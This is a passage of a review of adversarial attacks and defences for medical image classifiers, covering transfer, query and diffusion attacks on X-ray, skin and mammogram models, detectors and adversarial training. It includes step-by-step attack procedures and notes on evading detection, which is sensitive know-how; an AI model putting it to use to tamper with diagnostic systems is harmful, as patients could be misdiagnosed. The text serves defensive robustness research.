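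In *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rao, Cao and colleagues attacked four networks trained on CheXpert. Before the attacks, the networks had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.88. PGD perturbations computed on DenseNet-121 lowered that network's AUROC to 0.03. The same perturbed images lowered the AUROC of ResNet-50 to 0.28, VGG16 to 0.33 and Inception V3 to 0.45.

FGSM perturbations from DenseNet-121 transferred less well than PGD perturbations and left the other three networks at about 0.49. This is consistent with the skin results, because FGSM and PGD had the same budget here, while the skin experiment compared FGSM with attacks that minimize the size of the perturbation.

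The results depended heavily on the surrogate model. PGD perturbations from VGG16 left DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 at about 0.15, but those from Inception V3 left them at 0.55 and 0.51. Inception V3 takes 299 by 299 pixel images and the other models take 224 by 224, so resizing may have weakened perturbations transferred between it and the others.

An attacker who does not know which surrogate will work best can use several. Rao and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks,

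$$l(x) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(l_1(x) + l_2(x) + l_3(x)\right)$$

and computed each perturbation on the average, so that it had to mislead all three together. They then tested it on the fourth network. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those from the most effective single surrogate, for PGD and for the attack that randomly resizes the image before computing each gradient.

| Target | PGD, best single surrogate | PGD, three surrogates | Resizing attack, best single surrogate | Resizing attack, three surrogates |
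|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.152 | 0.104 | 0.106 | 0.068 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.109 | 0.123 |
| VGG16 | 0.335 | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.149 |
| Inception V3 | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.356 | 0.206 |

With PGD, using three surrogates was hardly better than using the best single one, and slightly worse against VGG16. With the resizing attack, using three helped a lot against VGG16 and Inception V3. The practical advantage is larger than it appears in the table, because an attacker cannot identify the best surrogate without testing the target. With PGD, an attacker who happened to choose Inception V3 would have reduced the other networks' performance to about chance, but not far below it.

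All these attacks used an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, but the pixel scale was not stated. This could mean about 76 brightness levels if pixels ran from 0 to 1, about 38 if they ran from −1 to 1, or about 17 after the usual ImageNet preprocessing, which divides them by a standard deviation of roughly 0.225. Even 17 levels is more than six times the largest budget that Bortsova and colleagues considered subtle. In white-box tests with different budgets, the attacks stopped improving or became weaker as $\epsilon$ approached 0.3, which also suggests that the budget was large. The experiment is useful for comparing surrogates, but it probably overstates how well a faint perturbation would transfer.

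### Shared pretraining and training data

In most medical transfer experiments, the surrogate and target had the same training images and the same kind of starting weights. Bortsova and colleagues varied both. They trained Inception V3 and DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14, some from ImageNet weights and some from scratch, and attacked them with FGSM and PGD at a budget of about 2.6 brightness levels. Without an attack, the average AUROC was 0.78 for the pretrained networks and 0.75 for those trained from scratch. The table shows the AUROCs under attack when the target and surrogate had the same training images.

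| Target | Surrogate | Same design | Different design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Pretrained | From scratch | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| From scratch | From scratch | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| From scratch | Pretrained | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Attacks transferred best when both networks were pretrained. Two pretrained networks of the same design start with identical weights, which may lead them to learn similar features. But pretraining also increased transfer between different designs, which cannot start with identical weights. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that both networks keep some features learned from everyday photographs, which brings their decision boundaries closer together.

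Their results for other kinds of images fit this explanation. On photographs of the retina, pretraining raised the AUROC on unaltered images from 0.86 to 0.94, and attacks between pretrained networks of the same design reduced it to 0.00. On lymph node tissue, pretraining did not improve accuracy, and it made attacks transfer less well. They did not test skin images. Skin classifiers may be closer to the retinal case, since they usually rely on pretraining to make up for small datasets, but this is a guess.

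*Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* describes a related weakness. An attacker can use everyday photographs instead of medical images to compute a universal perturbation against a pretrained medical classifier.

Attacks also transferred less well when the surrogate and target were trained on different images. For X-ray networks of the same design trained from scratch, the target's AUROC under attack was 0.48 when the surrogate was trained on the target's own images, 0.56 when it was trained on an equally large set from other patients, and 0.59 when it was trained on half of that set. When the designs differed, using other patients' images raised the AUROC only from 0.64 to 0.65.

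The last experiment most closely matches the situation of a hospital that trains a classifier on its own small collection. The targets were trained on about 4,000 X-rays and the surrogates on about 43,000 from other patients. A pretrained target's performance fell from 0.69 to 0.58 when the surrogate had the same design and to 0.62 when it had a different one. The performance of a target trained from scratch barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.63. However, that network was not very good even before the attack, so a hospital that chose it for its resistance would have a less accurate classifier.

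Finlayson and colleagues gave their attacker a surrogate with the same design, pretraining and training data as the target, the combination that transferred best on X-rays in these tests. Their 15.1% is therefore a reasonable estimate for an attacker who can rebuild the target from public parts, but it probably overstates the threat to a classifier with private training data and an unknown design.

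### Transformers

Curl and colleagues ran the largest transfer experiment, which is also one of the hardest to interpret. It covered 3,500 combinations of dataset, budget, attack, surrogate and target. In 980 of these, the surrogate and the target were the same network. In the rest, the average success rate per pair ranged from 91.1% to 93.4% for transformers and from 72.0% to 82.4% for convolutional networks. They conclude that an attacker with one transformer can reliably attack others.

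But these rates have the same weakness as the paper's white-box results, because the networks had never been fine-tuned on medical images and many answers would have been wrong without any attack. Random guesses among the seven skin diagnoses would be wrong about 86% of the time, and the paper doesn't report the accuracy on unaltered images needed to correct for this.

The results for different budgets strengthen this doubt. As the budget rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the transfer success rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. Curl and colleagues take this as evidence that success depends little on perturbation size, but a simpler explanation is that most of the answers were already wrong before the attack. In the X-ray tests by Bortsova and colleagues, whose networks had learned the task, a sixfold increase in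 the budget lowered the AUROC under PGD from 0.65 to 0.45.

Of the seven attack methods, an ensemble attack had the highest average transfer success rate, 92.3%, but this figure has the additional problem that the attack may not have been black-box. As described, the attack combines the gradients of all surrogates in the same family. Every target also served as a surrogate, so the attack may have used the target's own gradients.

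Curl and colleagues did not test whether attacks transfer between transformers and convolutional networks. Sadik and colleagues set out to test this for skin diseases. If their results for convolutional networks do measure transfer, perturbations computed on a transformer did much less damage to ResNet-50 and VGG16 than to the transformer itself.

### Querying the target

A query attack needs no surrogate, so it isn't affected by differences in design or training data between a surrogate and the target. One simple method, SimBA, picks a random pattern and adds a small amount of it to the image. If the target's confidence in the correct answer falls, the attacker keeps the change as part of the perturbation. If not, the attacker tries subtracting the pattern, then moves on to another.

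Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, adapted this method to the skin and pneumonia classifiers from the earlier work on universal perturbations. They kept a change only if it lowered the target classifier's total confidence across many images. A perturbation of limited straight-line length (L2 norm) changed more than 70% of answers on skin images. On chest X-rays, it changed about 40% of answers for Inception V3 and 50% for the other two networks, mostly by making them label everything "pneumonia".

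These results show that the outputs of such classifiers contain enough information to guide a search. They do not give a success rate for per-image attacks, because the perturbations were universal. The search used 1,000 skin images and up to 5,000 rounds with two trials each, or up to 10 million queries. With the same limits, a search for a single image would take at most 10,000 queries.

Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, did run a per-image query attack on both kinds of images. They changed only one to three pixels in each image. One pixel of a 224 by 224 colour image can take about 842 billion combinations of position and colour, so they used differential evolution, a search modelled on breeding. It works as follows:

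1. Generate 100 random candidates, each consisting of a position and a new colour or grey level for every pixel to be changed.
2. Make 100 new candidates by taking one existing candidate and adding half the difference between two others.
3. Send the altered images to the classifier and compare each new candidate with an old one, keeping the more successful of the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 100 rounds, or stop early once the attack works.

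The attack takes at most about 10,000 queries per image. On skin images, it could make the classifier label a melanoma as an ordinary mole, but making it label ordinary moles as diseases was easier. On the Kermany chest X-rays, it got some normal images labeled as pneumonia, and more of them as the number of changed pixels rose. It did not succeed in getting pneumonia images labeled as normal, even with more changed pixels.

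The classifier's own bias probably explains much of this difference. Before the attack, it recognised every pneumonia image but also labelled 35% of the images of healthy children as pneumonia. Many of the normal images it classified correctly were probably so close to the decision boundary that changing a few pixels could change their label. The experiment suggests that changing a few pixels is not enough to hide pneumonia from this classifier. A better-balanced classifier might also resist attacks that try to make normal images register as pneumonia.

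Tsai and colleagues had more success than Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, whose single-pixel attack failed on all 200 X-rays. In both experiments, the attacker could change very few pixels. Query attacks that can change the whole image are much stronger, but the best figures for them come from everyday photographs.

Some of these attacks need only the target's final label, not its confidence. They typically start from an image that the target already misclassifies, such as the original mixed with heavy noise, and move it back towards the original while keeping the wrong label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) reports tests of one such attack with up to 25,000 queries per image. The method in *ADBA* (2024) needed fewer than 800 on average, and its best version succeeded on more than 99.3% of images for each of six networks.

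If medical classifiers are similarly vulnerable, an attacker who can query one and see its output could succeed far more often than by transfer, whatever data the hospital used for training. But *You Only Query Once* (2021) points out that such query attacks are easy to detect because they usually send thousands of slightly modified copies of the same image. A transfer attack submits the altered image to the target only once.

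## Whether clinicians, detectors or hardened models resist the attacks

Researchers who claim that adversarial perturbations are invisible usually base this on looking at a few example images themselves. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues judged the visibility of their attacks by eye, and Paschali and colleagues relied on structural similarity, which a program calculates without a human viewer.

*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) still relies on visual inspection to call perturbations of chest X-rays imperceptible at an $\epsilon$ of 0.021. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (2024) describes an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 as faintly visible on radiology images, though almost undetectable on images of eyes and tissue. The two papers may use different pixel scales. Neither paper shows whether a doctor who didn't know about the attack would notice anything.

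### What doctors notice

In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues asked a clinician to diagnose X-rays they had altered to mislead two kinds of classifier, one for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and one for 15 findings at once. The clinician's diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the first task and 73.8% in the second.

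Their method does not add a perturbation to the pixels. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works by removing noise under the guidance of a text prompt:

1. An encoder compresses the X-ray into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z_0$.
2. The program mixes random noise $\eta$ into the latent.
3. The generator estimates the noise, guided by the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a made-up word whose meaning the attacker can adjust.
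4. The program subtracts the estimate $\hat\eta$, and a decoder turns the result back into an X-ray.
5. The classifier diagnoses this X-ray, and the gradient of the attacker's loss adjusts the part of the system that interprets the prompt. The generator and the classifier stay fixed.

If $\alpha$ is the share of the original signal that survives the mixing in step 2, the new latent differs from the old one by

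$$\hat z_0 - z_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\,(\eta - \hat\eta)$$

A perfect noise estimate would return the original X-ray, apart from small compression losses. The attacker looks for a prompt that makes the estimate slightly wrong in a way that changes the diagnosis. *Prompt2Perturb* (Medghalchi et al., 2025) had earlier used a text-guided attack of this kind on breast ultrasound.

Pal and colleagues formulate the attack as input-dependent. The search starts from one image and, among the versions that mislead the classifier, keeps the one closest to the original. They do not state whether they reset the prompt's interpretation before each new image. If they fitted it once and reused it for the whole collection, the attack would count as universal, even though the change would still vary between X-rays.

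The clinician's readings are better evidence than the researchers' own impressions, but they appear to come from only one person. The clinician was asked about diagnosis, so the readings do not show whether the images looked tampered with. They also cover only the diffusion images, not the FGSM and PGD images that Pal and colleagues made for comparison.

The 73.8% is harder to interpret. With 15 possible findings, a reading can change in more ways, and a doctor who sees the same unaltered X-ray twice may give two different answers. *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), a study of tissue images, controlled for this by having a pathologist label 20 tumour images and their attacked versions without knowing the original labels. Without such a control, some of the changed readings on X-rays could be ordinary inconsistency. In others, the attack may have altered visible signs of disease, in which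 case the classifier's new answer was not clearly a mistake.

### A weak PGD baseline

Pal and colleagues found that their attack did more damage than FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Task and network | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
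| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| 15 findings, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| 15 findings, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
| 15 findings, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

In 2018, PGD reduced the AUROC of Finlayson and colleagues' pneumothorax classifier from 0.937 to 0.000. Here it barely affected two of the atelectasis classifiers, although these were weaker and should have been easier to mislead. PGD also did less damage than FGSM in three of the six rows, even though its 20 or more steps should do at least as much damage as FGSM's single step with the same budget and sensible settings.

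A small budget is an unlikely explanation. The PGD images had an average structural similarity of only 0.81 to the originals, and Pal and colleagues describe the perturbations as visible. (The diffusion images scored 0.91, which is also below the 0.97 to 0.99 of the skin attacks by Paschali and colleagues, though figures for different kinds of images are only roughly comparable.)

In the atelectasis rows, the attacks work on DenseNet but have little effect on the other networks. This looks like a transfer experiment, but the paper lists transfer between models as future work, so the weak results may instead come from badly chosen step sizes or some other fault in the set-up. The paper does not give PGD's budget, step size or number of steps.

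The table therefore does not show that the diffusion attack is stronger than a well-run PGD attack. An attack that flipped every atelectasis prediction would have given an AUROC of zero, so even the diffusion attack left many X-rays correctly classified. Its advantage is that its images look like ordinary X-rays, if more readers agree with the clinician.

### When the attacker changes the anatomy

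Doctors have more trouble when the attacker adds signs of disease to an image or removes them. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained image generators to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and remove it from others. The altered images misled a diagnostic model in 69.1% of the cases it had first classified correctly. Five breast radiologists judged whether each image was real and identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes.

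These readers had been asked to look for fakes, which is not part of routine work. Studying 100 pairs of real and altered mammograms did not clearly help, and two of the five radiologists became significantly worse at recognising real ones.

In *CT-GAN* (2019), radiologists read tampered lung scans in a blind trial. When asked afterwards, only one reported anything abnormal, some noise where the attackers had removed a cancer. The radiologists thought a third of the inserted cancers required immediate surgery or a biopsy.

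A faint perturbation does not visibly change the mole or the lung. Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert may easily catch such an attack because the software's wrong answer does not match what the expert can see. Ma and colleagues likewise expect very limited harm to diagnosis when medical experts are involved.

I found no experiment in these papers that tests whether clinicians would catch the errors these attacks cause on skin or pneumonia images. The argument that they would holds only if a doctor examines the image independently of the software.

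It is also weaker for pneumonia than for a large tumour, because pneumonia is often indistinct on an X-ray. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, point out that radiologists disagree about labels, so one physician may consider an image legitimate when another considers it adversarial. A wrong answer from the software would then look like ordinary disagreement between physicians.

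### Detection from the network's internal features

Software can look for traces of an attack that people cannot see. Ma and colleagues ran the attacks described earlier on their pneumothorax and melanoma classifiers, recorded each network's internal activations for normal and attacked images, and trained detectors to tell the two apart.

One detector uses kernel density, which measures how closely an image resembles the training images of the class that the network assigns to it:

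$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of training images of class $k$, $z$ is the network's internal description of an image, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. With $\sigma$ = 1, a training image at distance 0.5 contributes 0.78 and one at distance 3 contributes about 0.0001. An attacked mole image that the network classifies as benign may lie far from the benign training images, in which case its density is low.

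Another uses local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates in how many directions the data spread out around an image. If $r_i$ is the distance to its $i$-th nearest neighbour among $n$, the estimate is

$$LID(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{r_i}{r_n}\right)^{-1}$$

At every layer, the detector computes a value from the distances between an image and its neighbours. Four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give a value of 1.7, while four at 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give 12.5. The second value is higher because in a space with many directions most neighbours are about equally far away. The detector is based on the idea that a perturbation pushes an image off the thin region where real images lie and into the larger space around it.

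The simplest detector takes the 128 numbers in the layer just before the output, called deep features, and gives them to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A fourth detector uses a coarsely rounded version of the same numbers. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing attacked images from normal ones, so here a high value is good for the defender.

| Detector | Chest, FGSM | Chest, PGD | Skin, FGSM | Skin, PGD |
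|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.784 | 0.952 | 0.648 | 0.927 |
| Deep features | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| Rounded deep features | 0.876 | 0.921 | 0.865 | 0.955 |

The deep-feature detector scored above 0.98 against all four attacks on every dataset. Ma and colleagues report that the best detectors for everyday photographs often score below 0.80 against some of the same attacks.

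They attribute the difference to the network learning simpler features from medical images. Its internal maps are active over a large area of a photograph, so a small distortion blends in, but they often cover only a small region of a medical image, so a distortion elsewhere stands out. Heatmaps of the regions behind each prediction fit this account. Under attack, the network's focus moved from the ear to the face in a photograph of a cat, but from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis in medical images.

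The choice of attacks may also have made detection easier. PGD and the basic iterative method keep raising the loss after the predicted label has flipped, which pushes the model's internal features towards extreme values. Ma and colleagues did not test DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary.

Deep-feature detectors trained only on FGSM or only on PGD recognised the other attacks with an AUROC of 1.000, but this result looks better than it is. For this test, Ma and colleagues trained and tested on attacked versions of the same underlying images, so the detectors had apparently already seen the normal images they had to recognise. The main results do not have this problem because they come from separate images, although there were at most 107 of these for skin.

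A more serious objection is that the attacker in these experiments did not know about the detector. Attacks designed with such a detector in mind can defeat it, and Ma and colleagues expect that future attacks could produce features indistinguishable from normal ones. Their results show that standard attacks leave obvious traces in medical networks, which helps to catch attackers who do not try to avoid detection.

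### Detection by adding noise

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a detector for radiology that needs no training. It classifies an image, adds weak random noise, classifies it again and measures how much the prediction changes. They repeated this eight times per image and took the median. The detector flags the image if the change exceeds twice its standard deviation on clean images.

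Weak noise hardly affects the prediction for a clean image, but it often returns an attacked image to its correct class. This difference depends on the network's nonlinearity. In the linear three-pixel classifier from earlier, noise would raise the score about as often as it lowered it for both clean and attacked images, and the median score would barely change. The detector works on a deep network because attacked images tend to lie in small regions that the network misclassifies, and most random noise moves them out of those regions.

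On the Kermany pneumonia X-rays, the detector caught on average 99.1% of successful attacks on a ResNet, 96.3% on an Inception network and 92.2% on a vision transformer. It also flagged 2.5%, 3.7% and 4.0% of clean images, respectively. These rates exclude failed attacks and images that the classifier had already misclassified before the attack. When all 624 test images were included, the detection rate for the ResNet fell to 86.1%, although missing a failed attack does little harm.

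False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice. If a hospital processed 1,000 X-rays a day and an attacker altered one of them, the ResNet's detector would raise about 25 false alarms for every real one.

The iterative attacks also made the detector's task easier because they stopped as soon as the label changed. The resulting image is barely across the decision boundary, and a little noise can easily push it back. The PGD attack by Finlayson and colleagues ran for all 20 steps and left the classifier with an average confidence of 100%, so noise might be much less likely to change the label of such images.

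Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that nobody can craft an attack adapted to their method because noise destroys information, but they did not test this claim. They concede that the method is less resistant to patches, which they expect people to spot on an X-ray.

### Adversarial training

Developers can instead change the classifier. In adversarial training, they attack the network while it learns and train it to give the correct label anyway. Rao and colleagues, in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, minimised a mixture of two losses:

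$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda\, L(f_\theta(x),y) + (1-\lambda)\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss on the unaltered image, and the second is the loss on the worst version within the budget. They approximated that version with ten steps of PGD at 4/255. They set $\lambda$ to 0.6, so unaltered images counted slightly more. The network changes during training, so old perturbations stop working and the program has to compute new ones on every pass through the data.

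They also tested pixel deflection, which alters the incoming image without changing the network. It repeatedly replaces a random pixel with another from a small neighbourhood, then smooths the result. This disturbs the exact pattern the perturbation depends on. The table gives AUROCs for DenseNet-121 on CheXpert.

| Defence | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.878 | 0.027, at $\epsilon$ = 0.3 |
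| Adversarial training | 0.876 | 0.807 |
| Pixel deflection | 0.703 | 0.688 |

The first row overstates the improvement because it comes from a far larger perturbation budget than the 4/255 used in the defence experiments. The defences' effects on unaltered images are easier to compare. Adversarial training barely reduced performance on these images, while pixel deflection reduced it by 0.175. A hospital that used pixel deflection would therefore have a much worse classifier in daily use in exchange for protection against rare attacks.

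Pixel deflection also faced an easier test than adversarial training. Rao and colleagues computed its attack images on the undefended network, so the attack did not account for the defence. For adversarial training, they attacked the hardened network, so its result of 0.807 is more informative.

Adversarial training protects mainly against perturbations of the size used in training. The adversarially trained network's AUROC dropped sharply as the allowed perturbation grew. Above an $\epsilon$ of about 0.03, roughly twice the training value, combining adversarial training with pixel deflection did better, but the attacker again did not account for the pixel deflection.

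Mouton and colleagues used AutoAttack, which is more demanding than ten steps of PGD, to test adversarially trained networks. Their training loss penalises a network for giving different probabilities to an image and its attacked version. On the small pneumonia images, the hardened network's balanced accuracy fell from 83.7% to 73.9% under attack at 4/255, while ordinary networks scored almost zero. Across five medical datasets, the hardened networks had balanced accuracies between 57% and 74% under attack.

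Their hardened networks lost more accuracy on unaltered images than those of Rao and colleagues. Balanced accuracy fell by about 2 to 12 percentage points, for example from 88.6% to 76.1% on tissue images with nine classes. This fits their finding that nonrobust features carry diagnostic information. The hardened networks were more robust to blur, noise and compression on four of the five datasets, all except pneumonia.

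Most other recent results also point to a loss of performance on unaltered images when models are hardened. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes this loss as typical. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained networks for several attack budgets at once on small everyday photographs. One network was 94.2% accurate on unaltered images but still fell to 69.4% at a budget of 4/255 and 48.3% at 8/255. By contrast, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) found no loss of performance, but its model's task was to find faint objects in scans of a phantom, a manufactured stand-in for a patient.

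Pal and colleagues had less success with their classifier of 15 findings. Adversarial training raised its AUROC from 0.496 to at most 0.599 under PGD, and from 0.444 to 0.536 under the diffusion attack. The AUROC on unaltered images was 0.799. They describe adding altered images to the training set and retraining, but not computing new ones as the network changed, which may explain part of the gap. Blurring or compressing the images before classification helped even less.

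Few studies of chest X-rays have tested defences well. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 publications and found only two that considered strong defences, while five others used weak or already broken ones. Most included potentially strong attacks such as PGD but ran them with very few steps and small budgets.

### Average case or worst case

Some researchers question whether resistance to the worst perturbation is the right goal. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that it emphasises extreme cases that may be less representative of real medical use. They would measure how often a random change causes an error:

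$$R(x,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \Pr(\cdot\,|\,x),\ \|\delta\| \le \gamma}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(x+\delta) = y\}\big]$$

The expression in brackets is 1 if the classifier is still correct after the change $\delta$ and 0 otherwise. $R$ is therefore the share of changes up to size $\gamma$ that leave the diagnosis correct, and it depends on which changes are likely. A value of 0.99 means that one change in a hundred causes an error, a risk that a hospital might accept.

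In their experiments on tissue images, a ResNet-18 with 90.7% accuracy on clean images scored 66.0% under defocus and 40.2% under motion blur. A ResNet-50 scored 40.7% under motion blur. Such blur occurs without any attacker, and accuracy on clean images is little guide to how much it will reduce a model's accuracy.

However, the measure can be badly misleading against an attacker, who does not choose perturbations at random. In the linear classifier with 150,528 input values described earlier, random changes of one brightness step per value would almost never flip an image with a score of 3, so $R$ is practically 1, even though a change of the same size that follows the gradient flips the image.

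Even when errors are rare, an attacker without access to the model's gradients can find one by trying many random changes. If one permitted change in a thousand causes an error, $R$ is 0.999, but an attacker who can submit 1,000 random versions of the same image has a 63% chance of finding at least one that is misclassified.

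## What a per-image attack costs to compute

Defences would matter less if per-image attacks took too much computation to be practical. Hirano and colleagues wrote that such attacks are "difficult because they require high computational costs", but their article gives no running time, gradient count or citation to support this.

In an older version of the argument, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) points out that a per-image attack has to solve an optimisation problem from scratch for each new image, using full knowledge of the model. This is true, but it does not establish how long each problem takes to solve.

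The same research group did not always give computation as the reason. Three weeks before the 2021 article, Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020) wrote in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* that per-image attacks may be less useful to attackers because they depend on the image, but did not mention how much computation they require. In the 2021 article's discussion section, "lower costs" means using a single perturbation and not having to consider how varied the images are. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* again attributes lower computational costs to universal attacks, but supports this with a citation rather than a measurement.

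### How the universal perturbation is built

Hirano and colleagues used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences. Its universal attack works as follows:

1. Start with a perturbation $\rho$ of zero.
2. Take the training images in random order. Add $\rho$ to each one and classify it. If the label has already changed, go to the next image.
3. If it has not, compute an FGSM perturbation for the image with $\rho$ already added.
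4. If the two changes together flip the label, make their sum the new $\rho$ and shrink it to fit the size limit. Otherwise, discard the FGSM step.
5. After the last image, measure the share of labels that $\rho$ changes, then go through the images again.

Step 3 is a per-image attack, and the method runs it thousands of times to produce one universal perturbation. If a single per-image attack took too much compute to be practical, the universal perturbation would too.

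The original algorithm used DeepFool in step 3. Hirano and colleagues replaced it with FGSM because DeepFool takes more computation and cannot target a chosen label. Each FGSM step had a strength of 0.0024, which is about 0.6 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and 0.3 if they run from −1 to 1. For skin images, the limit on the change to any pixel value ($L_\infty$) was about 9.5 levels. Reaching it takes at least 16 steps in the same direction on the first scale, or 31 on the second.

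### What it achieved

The main measure is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes:

$$R_f = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\{C(x) \ne C(x+\rho)\}$$

Here $C(x)$ is the label the classifier gives to image $x$, and $X$ is the set of test images. The table gives fooling rates for perturbations limited to 4% of the size of an average image, measured by straight-line length ($L_2$) or by the largest change to any pixel value ($L_\infty$).

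| Network | Skin, $L_2$ | Skin, $L_\infty$ | Chest, $L_2$ | Chest, $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 81.7% | 79.8% |
| VGG16 | 87.6% | 86.4% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 87.9% | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 94.5% | 90.3% | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.8% | 82.9% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-169 | 93.8% | 84.2% | 67.6% | 71.3% |

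Random perturbations of the same size changed at most 16.7% of answers on skin images and 7.4% on chest X-rays, so most of the attack's effect came from the perturbation's pattern rather than its size.

The fooling rate counts all changed answers, including wrong ones that the attack corrects, so it differs from the error rate. Inception V3 classified 97.6% of the unaltered X-rays correctly. The attack changed 81.7% of its answers, so its accuracy under attack must have been between about 16% and 21%. On skin images, its accuracy fell from 87.7% to at most about 20%. Both drops are serious, but PGD usually reduces accuracy to 1% or less.

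The targeted version needed a perturbation only half as large, with a norm 2% of the average image's. At that size, the networks assigned more than 90% of test images to the chosen class in 25 of 28 combinations of network and target. The targets were melanoma and ordinary mole for skin images, and pneumonia and normal for X-rays. The three exceptions all involved VGG networks, and the lowest rate was 40.4%, for melanoma on VGG16.

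These success rates include images that the classifier would have put in the target class anyway. Inception V3 labelled 93.3% of skin images as ordinary moles under attack, but it gave that label to 65.6% even with a random perturbation. The attack therefore added the label to only about 80% of the remaining images. For melanoma, the rate rose much more, from 12.2% to 94.4%.

Universal perturbations transferred poorly between networks. Nontargeted perturbations computed on Inception V3 changed about 45% of other networks' classifications of skin images and about 10% of their classifications of X-rays. Targeted perturbations had almost no effect on networks with other architectures. An attacker using this method therefore also needs the model under attack, or one very close to it.

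The researchers also tried to make Inception V3 harder to fool. In each of five rounds, they computed ten universal perturbations, added them to half of the training images and trained the network for five more epochs (passes through the training set). They then attacked the retrained network with a new perturbation. The untargeted fooling rate fell from 92.2% to 82.1% on skin images and from 81.7% to 46.7% on X-rays. The improvement on X-rays is smaller than it appears, because the network now labelled most attacked X-rays "normal".

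Retraining worked better against targeted perturbations. On X-rays, the success rate of attacks targeting "pneumonia" fell to the level expected without an attack. For melanoma, it fell from about 95% to 30%, still three times the level without an attack. Retraining did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

By contrast, *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2019) found that adversarial training protects better against universal perturbations than against per-image ones. The weak results on medical images may be partly due to using only ten fixed perturbations per round, since a network can learn to resist those ten and still be vulnerable to others.

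### Counting gradients

Hirano and colleagues set the maximum number of iterations to 15. In the toolbox's algorithm, each iteration is a full pass through the training images and computes at most one FGSM gradient per image. The limit is therefore 15 × 7,000 = 105,000 gradients for the 7,000 skin images and 15 × 1,800 = 27,000 for the 1,800 X-rays.

The table shows how many images an attacker could perturb individually with the same number of gradients.

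| Per-image attack | Gradients per image | Skin images for 105,000 gradients | X-rays for 27,000 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 105,000 | 27,000 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 5,250 | 1,350 |
| PGD, 100 steps (the toolbox's default) | 100 | 1,050 | 270 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ version, 20 values of $c$ | 200,000 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

Changing one diagnosis, or a few hundred, takes far less computation with 20-step PGD than the universal method is allowed to use. The test sets in the 2021 article had 3,015 skin images and 540 X-rays. Attacking each image separately with PGD would have taken 60,300 gradients for the skin images and 10,800 for the X-rays, well below the limits for a single universal perturbation.

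The difference is even larger for the COVID-19 classifiers. Hirano and colleagues computed the universal perturbations on 13,569 training images, again with up to 15 iterations, which required at most about 203,500 gradients. Attacking their 231 test images with 20-step PGD would have needed 4,620.

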